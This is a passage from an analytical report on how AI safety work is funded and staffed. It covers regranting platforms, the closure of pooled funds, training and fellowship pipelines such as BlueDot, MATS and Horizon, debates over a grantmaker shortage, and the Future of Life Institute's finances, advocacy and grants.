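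In the earlier example with two evaluators, B would have to pay half of X's first $100,000 instead of leaving it all to A. If B then gave its last $50,000 to X or Y, A would have enough left to give Y a second $100,000, and each applicant would get $200,000. Splitting the cost gives B less reason to hide an interest in X and hope that A pays.

Nobody on the platform can block a grant that someone else wants to make. Lightcone may refuse to handle a payment through its own legal entities, but the funder can then send the money directly. Funders can therefore make grants that a cautious organiser like SFC might block, but the danger from a single enthusiast remains, with one less check against it. Funders can withdraw until they lock in their final amounts. After that they have two months to pay, and Lightcone permanently excludes anyone who doesn't.

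Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. On a $45 million round with fifteen evaluators, that averages at most $60,000 each. The fee pays for work that deserves a salary, but it also rewards evaluators for attracting funders and gives them no reason to advise anyone to give less.

Manifund, founded in 2023 by Austin Chen, uses a much simpler process. Applicants post public proposals, and anyone can give to a project or to a regrantor. In 2026 it had moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects by 1 November, with roughly two staff. One of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, runs a $500,000 fund and aims to make decisions within a week. Regrantors don't need a second evaluator's agreement, but readers can see the proposal and object to it. In another experiment on the platform, a single donor's $1 million funded 33 of 581 applications, at an average of about $30,000.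 Grants of this size are too small to sustain an established institute.

The three schemes use overlapping groups of people, so their decisions are less independent than they appear. Habryka, for instance, helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, received grants for Lightcone from Tallinn's fund, and now evaluates applicants on his own platform.

### What remains for the small donor

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious choice for effective altruists who wanted to give a modest sum towards reducing existential risk. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. It accepted 37% of applications and took a median of 29 days to respond. By 2025 it was making only about 20 grants a year, worth $1.2 million in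 total.

EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026. The outgoing managers blamed the decision partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. This friction was a serious handicap because grants to individuals had been one of the fund's specialities. *Closing the LTFF* says that about three quarters of the remaining money would go to the fund's traditional kinds of project, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and a quarter to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new name was meant to make donors judge the new fund's full-time head, Lowe Lundin, on Lundin's own record. By November the new fund was seeking donations but had not yet published any grants.

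Longview Philanthropy is closing its public fund too. According to Longview, the Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants. This was around 2% of the more than $75 million that Longview directed that year. The fund required a public report, whereas Longview sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, which it says lets it support riskier or confidential projects. The private funds are for people giving over $100,000. Lightcone Commons asks funders to see a real chance of distributing at least $50,000 in a round.

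People seeking small grants have fared better than small donors. BlueDot Impact now makes far more small grants than the Long-Term Future Fund did at its height. A newcomer who needs $10,000 can probably get it faster than in 2022, though it is more likely to come from Moskovitz's fortune.

The pooled funds never offered complete independence from rich donors. The Long-Term Future Fund granted $982,469 in July 2021, and Tallinn gave it $675,000 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). The fund's small donors also left the choice of projects to grantmakers from the same network. Still, hundreds or thousands of small donors are unlikely to all withdraw their money on the same day, or to give it on the condition that an organisation soften its tone.

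Small donors who still want to delegate their giving in AI safety can choose mainly between Manifund's regrantors and the Transformative AI Fund. Giving directly to an organisation can have more effect if Tallinn's fund has promised to match the gift. In 2025, about $9.7 million of the fund's $34.33 million was in matching pledges, which organisations could claim only by raising outside money. Applicants who accepted these terms got a boost in the fund's algorithm, which rewarded them for seeking other supporters. MIRI's fundraiser that winter used one of these pledges.

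The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also recommends grants beyond the level Tallinn provided. A small donor can use this list without paying for an adviser, but it comes from the same evaluators, so it has the same blind spots. Few small donors can justify the time needed to check the evaluators' work independently. Habryka suggests that funders set aside about 50 hours to choose organisations themselves, or ten to decide which evaluators to trust. Even ten hours is a lot of time to spend on a $690 gift.

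## 80,000 Hours, training courses and fellowships: how people are recruited

Many of the grantmakers, evaluators and researchers in the cases above entered the field through the same few institutions. A typical recruit learns about the subject in a student group or online, takes careers advice, completes a short course, wins a fellowship and then applies for a job, though few people go through every stage and some skip nearly all of them. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, has helped to pay for each stage, so it also influences who is available for its grantees to hire.

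### Student groups and careers advice

University groups are cheap to run and led by students, usually around a discussion course of about eight weeks on effective altruism or, increasingly, AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports organisers, and Coefficient Giving accepts applications for grants to groups.

Two of the field's main training programmes began among students. BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, according to its *About us* page. MATS, a research fellowship, was a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative when Open Philanthropy first funded it, with a grant of $250,000. For its first cohort, MATS had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, according to Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*.

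Surveys suggest that these early contacts matter. In the 2022 EA Survey, which drew more than 3,500 responses, personal contacts and 80,000 Hours were among the most common ways people had first heard of effective altruism. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people who it thought were doing, or were likely to do, valuable work on the long-term future. Many credited 80,000 Hours, student groups, LessWrong or friends.

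Both samples are biased towards the institutions whose influence they measure. The EA Survey recruits respondents through the movement's own newsletters, groups and websites, so a computer scientist who took up AI safety without joining effective altruism would probably never see it. Open Philanthropy chose people who were already promising or successful, which excluded those who had met the same groups and advisers but then done something else. The surveys therefore show which routes people in the field remember taking, but not how many people on each route drop out.

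80,000 Hours takes its name from the length of a working life. Its articles, podcast, job board and individual advice are free because donors, chiefly Coefficient Giving, cover the cost. For most of its history it compared careers across many problems. In spring 2025 its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, announced that it would concentrate on helping the world through the arrival of AI as capable as people. Older pages on other causes stayed online, but most new effort would go into AI. It was separating from Effective Ventures around the same time.

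The change makes sense if such AI is only a few years away, since advice takes years to produce experienced staff. The change also makes 80,000 Hours less likely to direct a doubtful recruit to a different problem. However, while it tells well-suited readers that grantmaking for AI safety may be their best way of having a social impact, it also warns that even entry-level posts are hard to get and that candidates usually have to build up experience elsewhere first.

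### An introductory course

BlueDot's courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity are free, take 25 to 40 hours and run online in small groups. The organisation trained 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and its total has now passed 10,000. In March 2025 it was accepting 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% of applicants to its governance course.

The most detailed results come from the 2022 alignment course. About 450 people applied, 342 received places, and the course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. BlueDot's staff judged that 18 of the students were already working on AI safety. Two years later they looked up every student online, sent out a survey, and counted 123 who worked on it more or less full time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had wanted to enter the field before taking the course. BlueDot thought most of the other 20 would not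 have entered without it.

The course therefore cost about £1,400 for each newcomer, or £7,500 for each of the 20 whose careers it may have changed. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of one year's salary. But BlueDot, which ran the course, had no comparison group and decided for itself who counted as working on AI safety.

BlueDot Impact's current claim, that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, is harder to assess because it gives no definition or method. If all 10,000 people it has trained counted as graduates, 25% would be 2,500 people, more than some estimates of everyone working on AI safety. The claim must therefore rest on a broad definition of an impactful role, or on far fewer graduates than the number trained.

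BlueDot has raised $71 million, including a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It has about 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year. Much of its recent growth has been in grants, which support people between finishing a course and earning a salary. *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* describes the first 77, which went mostly to people who had taken or taught BlueDot's own courses. Most paid for computing, typically a few hundred dollars at a time. The 1,276 grants that BlueDot had made by November 2026 averaged about $7,200.

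The largest grants to individuals are for people leaving other careers. BlueDot offers them $20,000 to $200,000 and takes an average of 12 days to decide, according to Manifund. It also gives grants to start new organisations, and introduces the recipients to Coefficient Giving and Longview. One organisation can therefore give a newcomer training, living costs, seed money and an introduction to the field's largest funder. This helps people without contacts, but it also gives BlueDot's staff significant influence over who enters the field.

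### A research fellowship

MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about 12 weeks. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and government. In autumn 2026, MATS went from two cohorts a year to three, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort. Around 600 reached the final stage and about 120, or 5.5% of applicants, received offers. MATS used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short of its minimum standard, and then to score the rest. For experimental research, the largest track, research skill counted for 50% of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS left the research score unchanged if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects they wanted to join, but multiplied it by 0.85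 if the experience was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant.

An applicant who scores 80 on everything and has directly relevant experience gets a final score of 80. If the same applicant has only distant experience, the research score falls to 48, and the final score is 0.5 × 48 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 64. It is sensible to want relevant experience for a 12-week programme, but the rule favours people who are already in the field.

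MATS charges fellows nothing and gives each of them housing, food, a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing alone come to about $5.2 million. Coefficient Giving is among the donors who pay for this.

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but doesn't say how it arrived at the figure. An older survey shows how uncertain such figures can be. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers the first four programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. In 2024, 72 alumni (46%) responded, and 78% of them said they were working on alignment. The true share could have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them were.

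Only 49% of those who answered had a job or internship in the field. The other 29% included in the 78% were doing research independently, which can mean living on short grants or savings. One respondent wrote that they had applied for AI safety jobs "for years now" and found short-term grants too stressful.

A 2025 survey of MATS alumni drew 123 replies, though MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that connections and validation mattered most, although more alumni mentioned skills than any other benefit. Much of a fellowship's value depends on employers knowing and trusting the mentors.

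### Horizon and the fellows in Congress

The best-known policy fellowship, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, grew out of Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy (2022) put $2.87 million into that year's cohort of its own fellowship. Remco Zwetsloot founded Horizon in 2022 as a separate nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy was its initial funder. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes fellows, mostly with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, working in Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense and think tanks such as RAND.

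According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*, more than 80 fellows have taken up posts and Horizon is training and placing another 35 in 2026. Fellows earn from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year for one or two years, so salaries for a cohort of 35 would cost roughly $2.7 million to $6.7 million a year. Horizon says that every fellow has found a placement, though fellows are easier to place because the host gets an expert without paying a salary. It also says that a large majority stay in policy afterwards. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the organisation to donors, puts the share at 100%, perhaps because Founders Pledge counted when fewer fellows had finished.

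Horizon appears to have a broader group of funders than BlueDot. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through two managers of donor-advised funds, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the filings don't show who recommended those gifts.

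The fellowship became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some were already involved in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI. Critics feared that the network's attention to long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Fortune (2023) summarised the story as one of an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

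Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight told the Washington Examiner that it was improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, and described the AI industry as inserting its staff into Congress. Horizon answered that it pursues no policy goals and does not select fellows for their ideology. The newspaper also noted that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, which hosts fellows, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

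Horizon advertises the fellowship and publishes a list of its fellows, so "covertly" seems wrong. Calling the fellows the industry's staff is also misleading. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI and had personal ties to AI companies, but it also funded people who wanted to regulate those companies. Outside organisations have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, largely because congressional offices can't afford enough expertise of their own.

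Stretton's concern about conflicts of interest is stronger. Horizon's answer deals with whether it tells fellows what to think, but a donor can influence policy without doing that. Paying for experts on AI and biotechnology gets those subjects more attention from Congress. A fellow who hopes to work later at a think tank that Coefficient Giving supports also has a reason to consider the donor's views. Finding out whether fellows changed policy would require comparing the bills and amendments of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that did not.

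### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese, who has counted the field's workers more than once, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, about 600 of them on technical research. In a comment on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), the Manifund regrantor Marcus Abramovitch assumed that the field had kept growing and estimated about 1,400 for May 2026. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that this was probably too low, because McAleese had missed staff at AI companies and academics doing relevant work. BlueDot puts the number at "a few thousand".

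The estimates differ mainly in whom they count. An engineer who protects an AI company's models from theft may be working on safety, on ordinary security or on both. A professor may supervise two doctoral students on the subject but spend most of the week on something else. Independent researchers may be in the field only until their grants run out. Counting the staff of specialist organisations is easier, but it misses more people as universities and large companies take up the subject.

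How important the training programmes look depends on how the field is defined. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, puts the number of MATS alumni at 446. If 75% of them work in the field, that is about 335 people, which would be nearly a quarter of a field of 1,400 but about a ninth of a field of 3,000.

### The shortage of grantmakers

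Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012, is now a managing director at Coefficient Giving. In May 2026 he wrote that donors hoped to give tens of billions of dollars to AI safety and governance over several years, but that too few people could find and check projects. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

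Hazell had argued much the same in March, guessing that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants full time. He himself joined Coefficient Giving because he was running out of savings after graduate school and it was the only AI safety job available to him.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for Jaan Tallinn's fund, replied to Muehlhauser with two objections. Hazell had told him that the people in shortest supply had about six years' experience and could manage others. Alexander wrote that if that was true, the advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of clever people would put a lot of effort into applying to an organisation that didn't want them. He also doubted that money had to go unspent. He named five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival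 and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators give away millions after a month or two of work.

Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient Giving had hired several people straight from university who had soon directed large sums, but that it could take only a limited number of beginners until it had more managers. Good organisations might still lack money because they wanted other donors, because extra spending would fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, because it had funded them recently, or because its staff had not reached them yet. He expected the new staff to spend most of their time on planning and on finding founders for organisations that did not yet exist, which takes much longer than judging applications.

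Only some of these reasons support the claim of a shortage. More staff at Coefficient Giving would help an organisation waiting in a queue, but not one that wants a different donor. The case for hiring therefore depends heavily on whether grantmakers can create good organisations by recruiting founders. Muehlhauser says this has gone well, and Coefficient Giving can point to successes. But someone deciding whether to become a grantmaker would need much more evidence of how often it works, as Aaron Scher, another commenter, argued.

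### Why employers can be short of staff and still reject almost everyone

Rejected applicants were angrier than Alexander. One, writing under a pseudonym, said they had been invited to apply, had read that the field lacked people, and had seen advertisements encouraging anyone in doubt to try, but then heard that too many people had applied. The commenter called the process humiliating and suspected that employers cared mostly about status. In June another commenter posted what appeared to be Coefficient Giving's rejection email for the same jobs. According to the email, there had been over 1,500 applications. By mid-October the organisation's careers page listed no open roles.

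An employer can reject most of its applicants and still be short of suitable candidates. If it wants 20 people and only 15 of 1,500 applicants could do the job, then even if it identifies all 15, it must reject 1,485 people and will still be five short.

Employers can't easily identify the suitable applicants. Suppose that 15 of 1,500 applicants are suitable, and that a written test passes 90% of them and 5% of the others. About 88 people will pass, but only 13 or 14 of them will be suitable. Separating them from the rest takes interviews and trial work, which use up the time of experienced managers, who are the scarcest staff. A reference from a colleague they trust takes much less of their time. Employers can therefore end up hiring people they know, or people their friends know, without meaning to favour anyone.

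The same example shows why job advertisements encourage weak candidates to apply. An extra application takes the employer a few minutes to review and might come from someone who will direct $30 million. The applicant may spend many hours on it for a very small chance of a job. Employers could make this fairer by saying how many people applied last time, how many got offers and what experience they had, though this would put off some applicants, possibly including a few good ones.

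The shortage also depends on how high employers set their hiring standards. Commenters asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the next-best candidates, or more managers, if the alternative was leaving millions unspent. Muehlhauser replied that people below its standard would take up too much of their managers' time. A poor grantmaker can also fund something harmful, so caution is reasonable, but its drawbacks grow the longer the money goes unspent. Hazell wrote in June that funders had begun to investigate grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

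Abramovitch also questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers. If the field had 1,400 people and 50 grantmakers, there were only 28 people per grantmaker, including many at companies and government bodies that need no grants. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the better comparison was with everyone who could work on AI safety if funded. That is a fair point about a growing field, but, as Abramovitch said, the number of such people has almost no upper limit, so the comparison could justify hiring almost any number of grantmakers.

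Peter Slattery, another commenter, suggested starting more people on very small grants or part-time work and giving larger budgets to those who did well. Strangers could then show good judgement without needing a reference. This would take longer than hiring someone's former colleague, but would probably find people the existing network has missed.

### Shared training and shared views

One commenter found that all the people Muehlhauser had named as successful young hires had gone to Harvard or Oxford. About two thirds of respondents to the 2022 EA Survey were men, and about three quarters were white. These figures describe effective altruism rather than AI safety, but many people recruited into AI safety come from the movement. Stipends also affect who can take part. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined without pay. The programme could have saved money on them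 by cutting stipends, but that would have made it harder for people without savings to attend.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined the field's online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions, and argued that these reinforce one another. Forums and advisers bring in people who find the case for existential risk persuasive. Some of those people then produce research and forecasts that make the case look stronger to the next recruits. As members take jobs in companies, universities and government, their shared assumptions spread with them.

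Carla Cremer, who had criticised the Future of Humanity Institute's research, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, unrepresentative group had built its own values into the study of existential risk. Cremer later wrote that some colleagues had warned them they could lose funding if they published the criticism.

Defenders of the field reply that its members disagree about a great deal. MIRI wants governments to stop frontier AI development, while other people from the same network help to build the models. In a small example of open disagreement, Alexander, who gives away donors' money, publicly challenged the largest funder in his reply to Muehlhauser, and the reply received more votes than the original post. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in AI, also came to fear the technology after long careers outside effective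 altruism. Every specialised field also trains its members in common ideas.

These replies refute the idea that everyone in the field thinks alike, but they don't fully answer Ahmed and colleagues. Alexander and Muehlhauser disagreed about hiring, not about whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Medical specialists share assumptions too, but they can test many of them in trials with patients, which isn't possible for human extinction. The study by Ahmed and colleagues is qualitative, so it explains how a mistaken belief could survive in the field but doesn't show how often that has happened.

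Selecting applicants for motivation probably strengthens the effect. According to the rejection email, the applicants who stood out could give a "grounded, specific rationale for why this work is important". An organisation can reasonably want staff who believe in its purpose. But someone who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated would struggle to give such a rationale, and might be especially likely to notice a weak argument in a grant proposal.

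Dependence on the network also varies by job. Someone who learns to train AI models at MATS can find well-paid work elsewhere, and so can risk offending a funder. 80,000 Hours warns that grantmaking experience may not be valued much outside AI safety, so grantmakers may find it harder to leave the field than many of the researchers they fund.

However, the network does take in new people. Of 647 people who had attended one of nine well-known AI safety fellowships, only about 12% had done another fellowship beforehand, so these programmes do not just recruit from one another. Muehlhauser also says that much of Coefficient Giving's success in starting new organisations has come from founders outside its immediate networks. These founders bring different experience and contacts, but most will still need Coefficient Giving's money to pay their staff.

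## The Future of Life Institute: one large gift and a public voice

In 2021 one donor gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency with a market value of more than $600 million, and the institute has not needed Coefficient Giving's money since. It has used the proceeds to set up other organisations, make grants and, increasingly, address the public.

### Musk's grant and Buterin's coins

Five people founded the institute in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark (Tegmark's wife), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn. The same five made up the whole board ten years later, according to the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). At first, volunteers did the work and Krakovna coordinated them. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax filings, lists no paid officers before 2021.

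The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. The institute used the money for what it calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. Longterm Wiki lists 37 projects that shared $7 million, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford was among the recipients. The Future of Life Institute received only $10.4 million in contributions from 2015 to 2018, so Musk's gift probably arrived in instalments and supplied most of its income. By 2020 contributions had fallen to $482,000.

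In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million on paper. Most of it was Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose creators had sent Buterin a large part of the supply without his asking. A charity records such a gift at the market price on the day it arrives, but selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth pushes that price down, because people are trading relatively small amounts.

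The institute lost $123.6 million on assets it sold in 2021. It lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices collapsed, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. Together, the losses equalled about two fifths of the $670.5 million in contributions it had recorded for 2021, leaving roughly $400 million.

### Where the money went

The institute gave away $372.7 million in 2022, nearly everything it had. At least half appears to have gone to two new charities closely tied to it. The Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, took in $163.3 million that year, according to Lucido's *Lightcone Foundation*. Siviq, another site that republishes tax data, lists the foundation's officers as Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. The Future of Life Foundation, which helps to start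 new organisations, received $25.0 million, according to Cause IQ. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* also lists $1.11 million to launch Wise Ancestors, a nonprofit with Aguirre on its board.

The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
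| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

Since 2022 the institute has kept little money of its own and received top-ups. Its *Audited Financial Statements* record donated investments of $4.25 million in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024. The annual report for 2024 gives income as about $85,000 because it leaves out that year's transfer, which it describes as money from "our endowment". In 2025 the top-up came from the Lightcone Foundation and was worth $45.2 million, or 99% of revenue. Other donors gave a total of $36,821. The institute says it is always trying to diversify its funding, but its *Financial Statements* for 2025 record that it did no fundraising that year.

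The Lightcone Foundation held $147.7 million at the end of 2022, enough to provide about $7.4 million a year at a withdrawal rate of 5%. The 2025 transfer was six times that amount, and annual transfers of that size would exhaust a $147.7 million fund in a little over three years. The foundation's investments may have grown since 2022, and other related bodies may hold more. Spending quickly makes sense for people who expect the danger to arrive within a few years, but it means the institute may eventually have to look for donors again.

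The public record is also incomplete. According to Impala's *Lightcone Foundation*, the foundation paid $10 million to a single recipient in 2023, apparently the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds. The public would not normally see who received the money next.

### Independence, and who checks the board

The Future of Life Institute says Buterin's gift "helps guarantee" its independence. According to its *Finances*, Buterin has no part in its decisions, and the institute refuses money from governments, large technology companies and anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Musk's company. Few organisations could afford to turn down so many rich donors.

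The institute has used this freedom to criticise AI companies. In *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025), the institute's policy director accuses Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft of lobbying against rules while talking about safety in public. He says they distract politicians with minor issues, present regulation as surrender to China, and ask Congress to override state laws. In 2024 the institute also had a panel of outside experts assess six AI companies, including Musk's xAI. The panel concluded that the companies aiming for artificial general intelligence had no adequate plan for controlling it.

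The institute still has personal ties to the companies it criticises. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Krakovna has worked at Google DeepMind for years. Brakel's talk suggests that these ties have not silenced the staff, though outsiders cannot tell whether they have softened the criticism.

The endowment has also removed the most common outside check on a charity's board, the need to persuade funders. MIRI had to find out in 2025 whether its old donors would pay for its new work, and the nuclear groups had to satisfy MacArthur's evaluators. If the Future of Life Institute's directors choose badly, the people best placed to stop the money are mostly the same directors, since four of the five were also the Lightcone Foundation's officers in 2022. Aguirre, the executive director, sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits, most of them closely related to the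 institute. In 2025 the institute paid one director $470,826 in salary and another $333,185 in consulting fees. These are plausible sums for senior people at an organisation spending $46 million, but a very small group approves them. The institute has a conflict-of-interest policy, and its auditors check the accounts for accuracy, but they don't judge how well the money is spent.

A small group that makes large grants quickly can run into disputes over its choice of recipients. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that the institute had signed a letter of intent to give $100,000 to the foundation behind Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark had signed the letter, and his brother had written for the paper. The institute replied that the offer depended on further checks, that it had rejected the proposal in November 2022 after making them, and that it had paid nothing.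 It condemned racism and antisemitism and denied that the brother would have gained from the grant.

The reply answers the charge that the institute funded extremists. It is less reassuring about the letter, which a few minutes of reading the newspaper should have prevented. The institute caught the mistake itself before paying, but the public learned of it from journalists, and no donor was in a position to demand an explanation.

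### Letters, advertisements and paid creators

The institute is best known for an open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 33,000 people signed, according to Longterm Wiki, among them Yoshua Bengio and Musk. No laboratory paused, and Musk launched xAI that year. Some researchers who study AI's present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter exaggerated what the technology could do and drew attention away from the people it was already hurting. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

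The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asks for more than the letter did. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Such a broad coalition makes it harder to dismiss the idea as the concern of one movement. But the statement sets no deadline and names no organisation to judge whether scientists agree, so people who want quite different laws could all sign it.

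The institute could probably have published both open letters without Buterin's money, because they cost little, but its advertising is far more expensive. It spent $1.0 million on marketing and communications in 2023, $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025. In *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) announced that the institute could spend up to $8 million on a new campaign, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Combs (2026), in *Protect what's human*, called this an "advertising blitz". All five states were due to elect a US senator that November. As a 501(c)(3), the institute may not support candidates, but it may pay for advertisements about an issue.

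The institute has spent much less on conventional lobbying. Its US federal filings total about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to Congress.wiki. The German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) lists three people who may lobby for the institute and states its aim of persuading Germany to open talks on a treaty about autonomous weapons. The institute declared no spending on lobbying in Germany in 2025. The register also names the Lightcone Foundation as the source of nearly all the institute's money, information missing from the institute's own finances page.

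The institute also pays other people to reach audiences unlikely to read an open letter. In 2024 it held a contest for creative work about superintelligence, which drew over 180 entries and paid $70,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for a short film, *Writing Doom*. A later contest offered more than $100,000 for digital media based on an essay by Aguirre. Its Digital Media Accelerator funds people who make videos and other content about AI safety. The institute accepts applications at any time but does not publish grant sizes. In September 2026 it said it was prioritising work on the industry's "race-to-replace", growing harms from advanced systems, and the risk of losing control of them.

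Creators know their audiences, and many would probably have made similar work anyway if they could have afforded to. But viewers who trust a creator may assume that the opinions and choice of subject are the creator's own, whereas they can see who paid for an advertisement. Clear disclosure in each video would solve most of this problem, but the institute would still influence which creators can work on the subject full time.

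### Whether opinion or law changed

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, a little over four months after the pause letter, and was 50% in June 2025. Pew surveyed about 11,000 people in each of the first two polls and about 5,000 in the third.

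Both the letter and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and millions of people tried in the following months, may have contributed to the rise in concern. Pew's surveys cannot separate their effects. The institute's paid communication is a much less likely cause, because it spent only $1.0 million on marketing in 2023 and concern did not rise further as that budget grew. This is also evidence against David Sacks's claim in Fortune that donors manufactured the public's distrust.

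Polls found support for the letter's proposal, but the level varied. YouGov polled more than 20,000 American adults in April 2023 and found that 69% favoured a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, used different wording with about 2,400 adults that month and estimated 51% in favour and 25% against. The institute's own survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe, or should never be built. That survey took place before the institute published its superintelligence statement, so it shows that many people already held similar views, but not whether the statement persuaded anyone.

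Someone could test the advertising properly by polling people in the five states and in similar states before and after the campaign. Choosing at random which towns saw the advertisements would be better still.

The evidence of the institute's influence on legislation is mixed. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the institute says its years of work helped shape the law. It had pressed for rules on general-purpose models, which the original proposal barely mentioned and the final law covers. Many governments, companies and members of the European Parliament also fought over those rules, so it is hard to say how much the institute changed. In California, the institute supported SB 1047, a bill requiring safety measures from developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, a narrower law that required less of companies.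 The institute had correctly predicted in its annual report that efforts similar to SB 1047 would succeed.

### The grants of 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists eight grants to organisations, which total $7.08 million according to Manifund. The largest, $2.3 million, went to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which does research and advocacy. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received $1.95 million, slightly more than the year before. HITRECORD, a film and television company, received $1 million for digital content about AI. The other five grants ranged from $129,000 to $550,000. The work they funded included an investigative reporting project, a fellowship for policy careers in Europe, a faith-based initiative in Utah and a project on "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI".

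These choices fit the campaign's attempt to reach religious and conservative Americans, whom effective altruism's donors had often neglected. The Future of Life Institute never has to apply to Good Ventures for funding, so it was well placed to fill part of the gap left when Good Ventures withdrew from Republican-leaning groups.

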